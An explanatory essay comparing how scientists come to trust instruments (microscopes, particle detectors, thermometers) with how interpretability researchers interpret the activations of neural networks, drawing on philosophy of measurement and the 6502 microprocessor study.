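# Complete Access Without Understanding in Neural Networks, and What It Changes About Trusting Instruments

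## How instruments earn trust, and what can be read inside a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in those steps, often billions of them, by adjusting them until the network does its task well. Anyone with a copy of the finished network can look up all of these numbers, as well as every number the network computes on the way from input to output, but none of them is labelled with its meaning. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what the numbers mean and how the network uses them. Mechanistic interpretability is the part that studies the network's internal computation as well as its behaviour.

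Scientists depend on instruments to study things they cannot check with their own senses, and instruments sometimes go wrong. Philosophers of science have long asked what justifies believing the results of a microscope or a particle detector. Such a justification is called a warrant. Interpretability researchers, whose instruments are software, must also decide when to believe the results.

### Telling a result from an artefact

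In 1981 the philosopher Ian Hacking asked whether we see through a microscope. He was asking how an observer using complicated apparatus can trust that a result is valid and not an artefact, something produced by the apparatus or the preparation of the specimen. Earlier philosophers had argued a great deal about how observations support theories, but had paid little attention to how experimenters get the observations. Working scientists had long faced the problem. Hacking recounts in *Microscopes*, a chapter of *Representing and Intervening* (1983), that as late as the 1860s there were serious debates about whether the globules people saw under the microscope were part of living material or, as turned out to be the case, artefacts.

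Hacking gave two main reasons for trusting a modern microscope. The first is intervention. A biologist who injects fluid into one part of a cell and sees that part change as expected gains confidence in both the image and the instrument. The second is independent confirmation. Electron microscopes show small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets, and fluorescence microscopes show the same dots in the same arrangement. The two instruments rely on unrelated physical processes, so Hacking thought it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both kept producing the same artefact. Biologists could therefore conclude that the dense bodies existed without knowing what they were.

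But sometimes only one kind of apparatus exists, or nobody can intervene on the object. For these cases, Allan Franklin and Slobodan Perovic's *Experiment in Physics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998, last revised 2023) adds seven strategies to Hacking's two, for a total of nine. Franklin had worked out the seven in books published in 1986 and 1990.

An instrument can fail its user in two ways. The user may miss a signal or imagine one, or may detect a real signal and mistake it for something else. Franklin and Perovic do not sort the warrants this way, so the last column of the table is a rough classification added to their list.

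| Warrant | Example | Guards mainly against |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | A biologist stains a cell or injects fluid into it, and sees the predicted change | Both kinds of mistake |
| Independent confirmation | Electron and fluorescence microscopes show the same dense bodies | Missing or imagining a signal |
| Calibration | A new spectrometer reproduces the Balmer series, a known set of lines in the light from hydrogen | Both kinds of mistake |
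| Reproducing known artefacts | A chemist dissolves a sample and finds the solvent's spectrum on top of the sample's own, as expected | Missing or imagining a signal |
| Eliminating error and alternative explanations | Scientists rule out every other source for apparent electric discharges in Saturn's rings | Both kinds of mistake |
| Using the results themselves | Galileo's spots of light near Jupiter behave like moons | Missing or imagining a signal |
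| A well-supported theory of the phenomenon | The mass of a newly found particle, the W boson, matches the theoretical prediction | Misreading a signal |
| A well-supported theory of the apparatus | Established physics explains how a radio telescope works | Both kinds of mistake |
| Statistical argument | A bump in particle data is too large to be a likely accident | Missing or imagining a signal |

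Some of these rows need justification. In the Saturn case, scientists excluded faults in the telemetry, the radio link that carried the data back to Earth. A fault there would have meant that the signal was not real. They also excluded lightning and dust, real sources that they could have misread as discharges in the rings. Calibration guards against both mistakes for a different reason. A spectrometer that shows the Balmer lines at all is sensitive enough to detect them, and if it shows them at the right wavelengths, its scale is correct too.

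The least familiar of the nine arguments relies on the results themselves, which can support trust in an instrument when they follow a pattern that a malfunction would be unlikely to produce. Galileo's telescope was primitive and might well have produced spurious spots of light. It is much harder to believe that it produced spurious spots that went into eclipse and obeyed Kepler's third law. Under that law, the cube of a moon's distance from its planet, divided by the square of its orbital period, is the same for every moon of the same planet. Robert Millikan argued in a similar way about electric charge. He recorded between one and two thousand changes in the charge on oil drops and found that each was a single fixed quantity or a small multiple of it.

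Theory helped physicists identify the signal of the W boson. They already had candidate events in their detectors, but a background process might have been mimicking the particle. Theory predicted a mass of about 82 GeV/c² (a unit of mass in particle physics), and two experiments measured about 81 and 80, with uncertainties of several units. Some other process could have produced the events, but it would have matched the predicted mass only by luck. The two experiments also provided independent confirmation, which often accompanies this kind of support from theory.

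The strength of statistical evidence depends on how often people look for an effect. In the 1960s particle physicists searched for new particles by plotting the number of events at each mass and looking for bumps above a smooth background. They informally accepted a bump of three standard deviations, which had a 0.27 per cent probability of arising by chance in any one bin of the plot. But anyone who checks a thousand bins containing only background should expect two or three departures of that size. Physicists were plotting a great many graphs each year, and once someone pointed this out they raised the threshold to four standard deviations, for which the probability is 0.0064 per cent.

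These strategies don't guarantee a correct result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, experimenters have applied them and still been wrong, the list of nine is not exhaustive, and no fixed combination of them is enough. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* defines a valid result as one that someone has argued for in the right way, using strategies like these, so a valid result may still be false.

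### What a network computes

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to them. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

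The individual steps are easy to follow. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron has weights of 0.5 and −1 and a constant of zero, the inputs 4 and 1 give 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 1, so it outputs 1. The inputs 1 and 4 give −3.5, so it outputs 0. The weights were set during training and stay the same for every input. The outputs 1 and 0 are activations, the numbers the network computes while processing one input.

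Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, set out how a transformer layer combines such steps. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from the noun that "it" refers to. The second part is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, a block of neurons that works on each position separately. If h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling, the layer computes

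h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds to the vectors it receives, so the vectors at any depth equal the starting vectors plus everything earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they often study it because later layers get their information from it.

Recording an activation requires no sensor, because the computer must already calculate each activation and hold it in memory, at least briefly, to run the network. A researcher adds an instruction to the program that copies the values at a chosen layer and token position while the network processes an input. Each recorded value is a reading, and any claim about what it represents or does in the network is an interpretation.

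A network with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers yields 131,072 readings for each token, counting only the residual stream after each layer. Barez and colleagues contrast this with neuroscience, where the internal states of a brain are much harder to observe and change. A researcher needs access to the network itself to take these readings. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot through its website sees only the text.

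### Why one neuron rarely has one meaning

The obvious plan is to interpret the readings neuron by neuron, but this works for only some neurons. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal case, a neuron that is strongly active whenever the current word is "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the output towards or away from blue-related content when someone changes its value. Early researchers found some neurons with a recognisable job, such as tracking quotation marks or the length of a line. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they are active for several things that seem unrelated. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, illustrates this with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

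One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activation vectors have dimensions. A feature is, roughly, a variable that the network encodes, such as whether the text is in French. Each feature can have its own direction, at right angles to all the others, only if there are at least as many dimensions as features. Under superposition there are fewer, so some directions have to overlap.

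A small example shows how this can work and when it fails. A flat surface has two dimensions, so only two directions on it can be at right angles, but Zhao draws five feature directions on one. Suppose they are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart, and numbered 1 to 5 around the circle. The network stores a feature by adding an arrow of length 1 in that feature's direction, and checks for a feature by measuring how far the combined arrow extends along that feature's direction.

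If only feature 1 is present, the measurement is 1 along direction 1, about 0.31 along directions 2 and 5, and about −0.81 along directions 3 and 4. A threshold slightly above 0.31 removes the false traces and keeps the real one. If features 1 and 3 are both present, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly along direction 2. The measurement is then 0.62 along direction 2 and only 0.19 along directions 1 and 3, so the same threshold wrongly shows feature 2 as the only one present.

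The general rule is that the measurement for feature i equals

xᵢ + the sum, over every other feature j, of (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ

where xᵢ is the true strength of feature i, wᵢ is its direction, and wᵢ · wⱼ is the overlap between two directions (zero if they are at right angles). Everything after xᵢ is interference. The interference stays small if the overlaps are small and if most of the xⱼ are zero, that is, if few features are present at once. This second condition is sparsity, and Zhao treats it as essential. Rare features are cheap to pack together because they seldom occur at the same moment, while common ones collide too often. Language seems a good candidate for such packing, since most of the things that a text might be about are absent from any given sentence. And in a space of several thousand dimensions there is room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles than there is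 on a flat surface.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons. In the small example, if the arrow's two coordinates represent two neurons and direction 1 is horizontal, the horizontal coordinate is 1 for feature 1, about 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and about −0.81 for features 3 and 4. All five features affect that neuron, and a value of 0.31 could come from either feature 2 or feature 5. But Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that neurons could become polysemantic even when there were enough of them for each feature to have its own.

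Whatever the cause, many researchers have moved from neurons to features as their unit of study. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that corresponds to a concept. They require the feature's strength to predict when the concept is present, and changes to the feature to affect the behaviour that goes with the concept. In practice the structure is usually a direction, and researchers measure its strength, as in the example, by how far the activation vector extends along it. Zhao describes neurons as coordinates of the architecture and features as hypotheses about the variables that the network uses, and researchers disagree about whether networks really contain features.

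### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from activations. To test whether a layer carries information about sentiment, for example, the researcher records that layer's activations on labelled reviews, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the property can be recovered from the activations, but Barez and colleagues emphasise that the network may not use it.

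Probes work only for properties that someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a way to search without such a list. It is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Its training penalises both errors in the reconstruction and the total size of the coefficients z, which keeps most of them at or near zero on any one input. The dictionary usually has several times as many directions as h has dimensions, in the hope that each direction will match one of the features that superposition has packed together. The directions have no names at first, so a person or another language model looks at the inputs on which a direction is most active and suggests a description. Zhao recommends treating the result as a proposed feature that still needs testing.

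Much of that testing uses interventions, in which the researcher changes an activation while the network runs and observes the effect on the output. Ablation removes an activation by setting it to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces it with the activation from the same place in a run on a different input. Steering shifts it in a chosen direction, usually by adding a multiple of a vector that points in that direction.

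Suppose a network completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and the same sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". To find where the network holds the difference, a researcher can run the Colosseum sentence and patch in one vector from the Eiffel Tower run. Suppose a score of how strongly the network favours Paris over Rome is 4 for the Eiffel Tower, −2 for the Colosseum and 2.5 for the Colosseum after patching. The patch has recovered 4.5 of the 6 points between the two runs, or 75 per cent, so the vector evidently carries information that matters for the answer.

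A well-known example of steering concerns refusal. Arditi and colleagues (2024), whose work Barez and colleagues summarise, took a chat model's average activations on requests it refuses and subtracted its average activations on requests it answers. Moving the activations along the resulting direction strongly affects how readily the model refuses.

All of these methods start with numbers that researchers can copy exactly, and researchers can repeat any run as often as necessary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in interpretability "our observations are exactly precise and our experiments perfectly reproducible", yet understanding remains elusive, which they see as a peculiar reversal of the sciences. The nine warrants come from work with instruments that can blur an object, miss it or produce a false one.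 Which of the nine are still needed if the reading is exact?

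## The view that the problem has been turned round

On one view, neural networks turn the old problem with instruments round. A microscopist could doubt whether the dots on the plate were really in the cell, whereas an interpretability researcher knows that the numbers are in the network and wonders what they mean. If a reading is exact, there seems to be little need for the warrants that guard against a missed or imaginary signal. Yet researchers who can look up every number in a large language model still cannot say how it does most of what it does.

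Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the clearest statement of this view, which they reach by asking what sort of science interpretability is. Natural sciences such as biology study physical phenomena by experiment, while formal sciences such as algebra study abstract systems by proof. Interpretability researchers watch what a neural network does, make a guess and test it, much as a naturalist would with an animal. They are not mainly trying to prove theorems about the network, even though it looks like an object for the formal sciences, since it is a mathematical function that always gives the same output for the same input.

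The "peculiar reversal of the sciences" is that interpretability researchers start with complete and exact mathematics and do experiments to make sense of it, whereas natural scientists start with observations and look for mathematics that describes them. This is a claim about the order of mathematics and observation, so applying it to instruments requires a further inference. If researchers already have the complete mathematics, no imperfect measurement stands between them and the object, so whatever makes the object hard to understand must come after the measurement.

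Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the interpretability researcher to a physicist who knows every fundamental particle and force, sees subatomic particles with the naked eye and can move each atom at will. Such a physicist might still not understand the weather. On their account, the researcher lacks the network's features, the variables it computes with. These are usually neither neurons nor weights, and researchers have to posit them, as physicists posited subatomic particles.

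The reversal still holds when features are compared with particles, because a feature does not exist apart from the network's numbers. Particle physicists also have readings, such as tracks and counts, and posit things to explain them, but an electron exists apart from the track it leaves, and a detector can miss it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a network's properties supervene on the low-level numbers, which means that two networks with all the same numbers could not differ in any other way. If a network has a feature for French, the feature is already there in the numbers, and a researcher who overlooks it still has all the readings.

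### Advantages over neuroscience

Neuroscientists also study networks that nobody designed, but they have far less access to them. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, listed six reasons artificial networks are easier to study than brains. He wrote the list partly to encourage researchers to use these advantages.

Neuroscientists can record from only some neurons, with limited choice over which ones, and can present only a limited number of stimuli. A researcher with an artificial network can record how every neuron responds to millions of images, without recording noise, and can return later to the same, unchanged neurons. Neuroscientists have put great effort into mapping the connectome, the graph of which neurons connect to which. Even a finished map would not show how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits.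 The weights of an artificial network give all of this information.

Some of the advantages come from the way people build and share networks. Image networks often reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, so there are fewer distinct neurons to study. Olah estimates that the first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, and that early vision in the image network InceptionV1, generously defined, has about 1,000. Researchers in different places can also study the same network. Olah and colleagues all know one neuron in InceptionV1, 4c:447, as a car detector. A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron in a mouse will soon lose access to it, and other laboratories cannot study it directly.

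Olah also cites intervention experiments. In some, researchers switched off neurons in an image generator, which removed trees or windows from its pictures. In others, they stopped a game-playing agent from detecting one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact.

Even so, Olah describes a difficulty that exact recording does not solve. A neuron that is active for pictures of dogs' heads might detect whole heads, ears, eyes, fur that parts in a certain way, or something unrelated to dogs that tends to appear in the same photographs. Nobody has a complete list of the possibilities, so researchers cannot run one experiment to choose between them.

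Another of the six advantages, feature visualisation, is a partial remedy. The researcher starts with random noise and adjusts it gradually to make the neuron more active. Except for the effects of any constraints the researcher imposed, whatever appears in the finished image is there because it raised the activation. If the image shows a complete dog's head, the neuron responds to the whole head, but if it shows only an eye, the neuron probably responds mainly to eyes.

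Olah was optimistic because researchers have the weights and know how each neuron works, so in principle they have everything they need to understand the networks. Sometimes they can even read an algorithm directly from the weights. The list is therefore good evidence for the part of the reversal that concerns access, but it doesn't show that understanding must remain hard. Olah was still making the comparison five years later, in a keynote at the neuroscience conference Cosyne. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), one neuroscientist's account of the event, Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers can't work out the models, they probably can't work out the brain either.

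### The argument in steps

Others can build an argument about instruments from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, though the paper does not number the steps. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A researcher who holds a network's weights can read any activation exactly, repeat any run and change any number.
2. Researchers with this access still do not understand how a large network does most of what it does.
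3. More readings, or more exact ones, would not by themselves give them that understanding.
4. So the main obstacle lies between the reading and its interpretation.
5. With microscopes and particle detectors, the main obstacle lay between the object and the reading.
6. So interpretability researchers face the problem of instruments the other way round.

The first premise comes close to describing how computers work, although people can still argue about how exact and complete the access is. Few researchers would dispute the second. The fifth is a contestable historical claim.

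The argument depends on its third premise. Without it, the lack of understanding might only mean that the field is young and has many numbers to work through. More recording and computing power would then eventually produce understanding, and the problem would not have been reversed.

The idea that a complete inspection may explain nothing is old. In section 17 of the *Monadology*, begun in 1714, Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and perceive, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. In the translation in *Leibniz’s Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, the visitor finds only "parts that push one another" and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to simple substances, not machines, which implies that interpretability researchers are looking in the wrong place. The work of the chemist and philosopher Michael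 Polanyi is a closer precedent for the reversal. Polanyi (1968), in *Life's Irreducible Structure*, called the layout of a machine "meaningless until we guess how the device works, and for what purpose". He argued that every part of a machine obeys physics and chemistry, but that the machine also works according to a design that nobody can derive from those laws. Interpretability researchers can only partly follow his advice about guessing the purpose, because they know what they trained the network to do, but no engineer chose a purpose for an individual neuron such as 4c:447.

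Neither Leibniz nor Polanyi tested the idea. A fair test of the third premise needs a system that researchers can record completely and that somebody already understands. If the researchers' methods fail on such a system, they cannot blame missing data or suppose that there was nothing to find.

### A chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a test of this kind in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They were worried about neuroscience, where many people believed that a shortage of data was the main obstacle to progress. This belief can't be tested on brains, because nobody knows the right answer to check a method against. So they took a computer chip from the 1970s, the MOS 6502, and studied it as if it were a laboratory animal. The Apple I used this chip, and an early Atari games console used a nearly identical one.

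Engineers understand the 6502 at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. It adds numbers with circuits called adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Computer science undergraduates learn all this, so Jonas and Kording knew what a good answer would look like.

Their access to the chip was about as complete as possible. An earlier team had dissolved the casings of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through light microscopes and worked out how the chip's 3,510 transistors were connected. The simulation based on this work gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours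 and simulated ten seconds of each.

They began by destroying things. In neuroscience, researchers study animals or patients with a damaged brain region, a lesion, to learn what that region was needed for. The equivalent here was to force one transistor permanently on, start a game and see whether the system got as far as drawing the first frame. Jonas and Kording did this to every transistor in turn. In 1,565 cases it made no difference, and in 1,560 cases none of the games would start. Another 200 transistors stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

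Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to treat the 186 transistors as specialists, for example by calling one a Donkey Kong transistor because only that game fails without it. Transistors do small general jobs, such as one step in adding two numbers. Suppose that a transistor matters only when an addition carries into the highest binary digit, and that Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that performs such an addition as it starts. Damaging the transistor will then stop only Donkey Kong, however often anyone repeats the experiment. But the transistor has no special connection with Donkey Kong, and a fourth game might need it as well.

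Every observation in that example is exact, and the damage does cause the failure. But it is a mistake to infer that a transistor is there for a particular game just because the game needs it. Researchers may be tempted to make the same inference when they ablate a neuron in a language model and one ability disappears.

Recordings from the running chip were misleading in a similar way. Neuroscientists often plot a neuron's firing rate against some property of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a firing, and plotted a transistor's firing rate against the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors gave strong, tidy curves. The paper shows five of them, and Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that none was directly related to the pixel's brightness. The curves probably reflected different stages of the game. A probe can mislead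 in the same way when it recovers a property that the network does not use.

Four of the other analyses gave results that looked meaningful and explained little.

| Analysis | Result on the chip | What it left out or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types, including some that hold a state and some that mostly act as inverters | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
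| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs were nearly independent but the whole group was not, as in real neurons | The pattern did not reveal how the transistors interact |
| Average activity in each region | Rhythms that differed between regions and resembled brain signals | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality, which checks whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Registers influence the accumulator, a store for the results of arithmetic, which is correct | In Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |

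The most ambitious analysis used all the transistors at once. It applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which rewrites the recorded activity as a sum of a few components, somewhat as a sparse autoencoder does with activations. Jonas and Kording chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable result, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two components matched signals from the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. The method had therefore found real variables in the chip. But identifying them required the list of known signals, and knowing that a chip has a clock explains little about how it runs a program.

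Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a processor, and they advise scepticism about generalising from one to the other. Their simulator was too slow to play the games for any useful length of time, so they studied only the start-up of three games. They also admit that converting transistor states into firings may have introduced artefacts, and that newer methods might do better than the mostly classic ones they used. They conclude that neuroscientists would not understand the chip with their current approaches, not that they never could.

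They also say what would have helped, which bears on the premise that more readings would not bring understanding. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. More data would not have given them that hypothesis. But they also wanted to make the chip repeat a single operation, or to control exactly which code was running when they damaged a transistor, and those experiments would have produced new and useful readings. The premise therefore seems right about more recordings of the same three games, but too strong if it covers recordings from well-designed experiments.

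Interpretability researchers are better placed to design such experiments because they can give a network any input they like, including two sentences that differ in a single word. Jonas and Kording had nothing comparable. The chip study is therefore weaker evidence about neural networks than about neuroscience. But the chip had a known circuit diagram that could expose a mistake like the Donkey Kong transistor, and researchers have no such diagram for checking a tidy result about a language model.

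### Which kinds of transparency a network's owner has

Terms from the philosophy of computer simulation help explain how someone can have complete access to a process and still not understand it. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that matter for justifying or understanding the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thought most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because they are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand.

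If the relevant elements include every calculation, a large network is opaque even to its owner. A network with 131,072 residual stream readings per token would produce about 65 million for a page of 500 tokens. Someone who read one number a second, day and night, would need about two years to finish the page.

But a faster reader might be no better off. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. Weinberg wrote that it would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", in which no one could recognise the turbulence or the temperature. The tape would be a complete record of the molecules, but turbulence and temperature belong to a different description of the water, which the tape does not supply.

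Other philosophers have criticized the definition of opacity. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers it too narrow. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects to its emphasis on speed, since people can examine the record of a calculation afterwards. They could also check every step and still not see how the steps together produce the result. Creel therefore divides transparency into three kinds and argues that a person can have any one of them without the others.

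Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Climate modellers can lose it when they add many small patches that make the program work but have no principled basis. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists lacked some of it, as scientists on the Dark Energy Survey found when they compared two standard software packages and discovered errors in the code that the field had not noticed. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody would discover this by studying the algorithm or the code.

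The owner of a neural network has a good deal of run transparency, because they can save the input, record every activation and repeat the run. It is less clear that they have structural transparency. Creel grants that someone with the input and the weights could trace every neuron's response through to the final classification, and so could in a sense know how the code carries out the algorithm, at least for smaller networks. But with ordinary software, people also rely on a map of the parts and how they interact, and such a map is not enough when the parts are as tiny, simple and numerous as neurons.

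The owner lacks functional transparency, but only in part. A network involves two algorithms, the one that trains it and the one it learns. People wrote the training algorithm and know how it works, but they do not understand the learned algorithm well enough to say why the network classifies an image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a similar distinction using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation. They think researchers know essentially everything about a network's implementation, and that interpretability is about the other two levels.

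The reversal is less mysterious in these terms. Someone can have nearly perfect run transparency and very little functional transparency. Jonas and Kording were in that position when they set aside what engineers had taught them about the chip. The knowledge they lacked was in a textbook, but nobody can be sure that humans can obtain the corresponding knowledge of a neural network at all.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this possibility seriously. They hold that a trained network contains one true explanation of its own behaviour, but that this explanation might depend on what they call alien concepts, which the network uses but no human could grasp, even with effort and good teaching. If networks rely heavily on such concepts, even perfect access will not help us understand them. They call the opposite conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Leaving aside some conditions on the kind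 of intelligence it covers, the strong version is that humans can understand everything important to such a system's behaviour, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the weak version as essential to the whole field but offer no argument that it is true.

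## The view that instruments always depended on interpretation

The argument for a reversal includes the historical claim that, with microscopes and particle detectors, the main difficulty was getting from the object to a reading. Work by philosophers of measurement makes this doubtful. On their account, scientists could often read older instruments easily and still not know what to conclude from the readings. If so, interpretability researchers face a problem that scientists already had with those instruments.

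The X-ray photographs of DNA clearly depended on interpretation. *Experience Generalized* (2025), a book chapter on how instruments have replaced the human senses, contrasts them with nineteenth-century microscopy. When Walther Flemming saw coiled threads in a cell nucleus, the image resembled the thing that produced it. Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's photographs consisted of streaks and spots, and however sharp they were, only someone who knew how X-rays scatter from a crystal could work back to the structure. James Watson recognised a helix in one of them because he had already learned what pattern a helix would produce.

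### Indications and outcomes

*Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) distinguishes two things that people often call the result of a measurement. An indication is the final state of the instrument, such as a pointer's position or the digits on a display. An outcome is a claim about the object, often of the form "quantity Q of object O has the value q, with uncertainty U". Scientists infer the outcome from the indication, and this inference depends on a model, which is a simplified description of how the object, the instrument and the surroundings affect one another.

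The same indication can therefore lead to different outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* mentions correcting for a measuring rod that grows longer as it warms. Suppose the marks on a steel rod are correct at 20°C, and someone using it at 40°C correctly reads that a beam reaches exactly to the 1,000 mm mark. If their model ignores temperature, they will conclude that the beam is 1,000 mm long. But steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree, so a model that includes expansion gives a length of 1,000.24 mm.

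Even exact counting requires a model. The official second is 9,192,631,770 periods of a certain transition in a caesium atom at absolute zero. In *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, Isaac (2019) draws on Tal's work to point out that nobody can probe caesium at absolute zero. Physicists count the transitions of warmer atoms, then use a model to calculate how far their count differs from the ideal one.

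An activation fits Tal's definition of an indication, though Tal was not writing about neural networks. If a researcher records the number 3.7 at some layer, "the network has registered that this text is in French" is an outcome, and "the network intends to mislead the user" is a much stronger one. Adding a probe does not complete the inference. Suppose a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones gives a score of 0.9. Two researchers will draw different conclusions from that score if one assumes that the activations track what the network treats as true and the other assumes that they track what people commonly write.

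### Why nobody could check a thermometer

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes one form of the difficulty of telling which model is right. He calls it the problem of nomic measurement, where "nomic" means "concerning laws". NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, sets out the problem in four steps.

1. Scientists want to measure a quantity X.
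2. They cannot observe X directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y.
3. For this they need a law that gives X as a function of Y: X = f(Y).
4. They cannot discover or test f by experiment, because they would have to know X as well as Y.

With a thermometer, X is the temperature and Y is the height of the liquid. Makers usually marked the height in freezing water and in boiling water, called these 0 and 100, and divided the space between them into equal steps. The two marks fix f at two points. Dividing the space equally means assuming that the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree in between.

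The assumption cannot hold for every liquid. Each row below gives the readings of three thermometers at the same temperature.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

All three columns were easy to read, and a finer scale would only have recorded their disagreement in more detail. At most one could be right in the middle of the range. But as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen remarks of the time before anyone had a trustworthy thermometer, "there is no thermometer to settle that question" (quoted by Isaac).

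Some thinkers have denied that there was anything to settle. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927 that each measuring procedure defines its own quantity, so that mercury and alcohol thermometers, strictly speaking, measure different quantities. Ernst Mach held that the choice of a standard liquid was a convention. Tal notes that Bridgman's view, operationalism, makes every procedure automatically reliable. Similarly, if an interpretability researcher defined deception as a high score on a particular probe, the probe could never be wrong, but a low score would not reassure anyone worried about deception in the ordinary sense.

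Others tried to calculate the true temperature. In 1772, Jean-André De Luc reported mixing hot and cold water in known proportions. He reasoned that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should give a mixture halfway between them, at 40 on his scale, where water boiled at 80. A mercury thermometer in the mixture showed 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so De Luc favoured mercury.

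De Luc assumed in his calculation that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. René-Just Haüy's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were cooler than De Luc had calculated, while John Dalton's implied that they were warmer. To measure how much heat water needs for each degree, someone would already have needed a thermometer they could trust.

Pierre-Simon Laplace tried in 1821 to derive the law from a theory of heat. Like many of his contemporaries, he thought heat was a substance, caloric. If ρ is the density of a gas and c is the amount of free caloric in each molecule, his assumptions gave a pressure P and a temperature T of

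P = K₁ρ²c² and T = K₂ρc²

where K₁ and K₂ are constants. Combining the two gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. If the pressure stays the same, the temperature is then proportional to 1/ρ, and so to the volume of the gas, which would make air the ideal filling for a thermometer. This was close to the truth, but caloric does not exist. Laplace had reached a good law from a bad theory, and his contemporaries had no independent way of checking either.

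Philosophers call the general difficulty the problem of coordination. In Tal's example, scientists need a reliable way of measuring mass to test a theory of mass, but they need a theory of mass to judge whether the measurements are reliable.

### Regnault's answer

In work published in 1847, Henri Victor Regnault found a way to choose between thermometers without a theory of heat. He required thermometers of the same type to agree with one another in the same circumstances, a condition he called comparability.

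Mercury thermometers failed because their readings depended on the type of glass. When an air thermometer stood at 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal showed 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass showed 354°C. The glass expands along with the mercury, and different kinds of glass expand differently. Regnault then compared two air thermometers filled to different densities. Up to about 340°C, their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees.

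Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) describes comparability as a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity, since one situation cannot have several incompatible temperatures. Chang calls this assumption the principle of single value and holds that neither logic nor experience can justify it. It is still a much weaker assumption than De Luc's or Laplace's.

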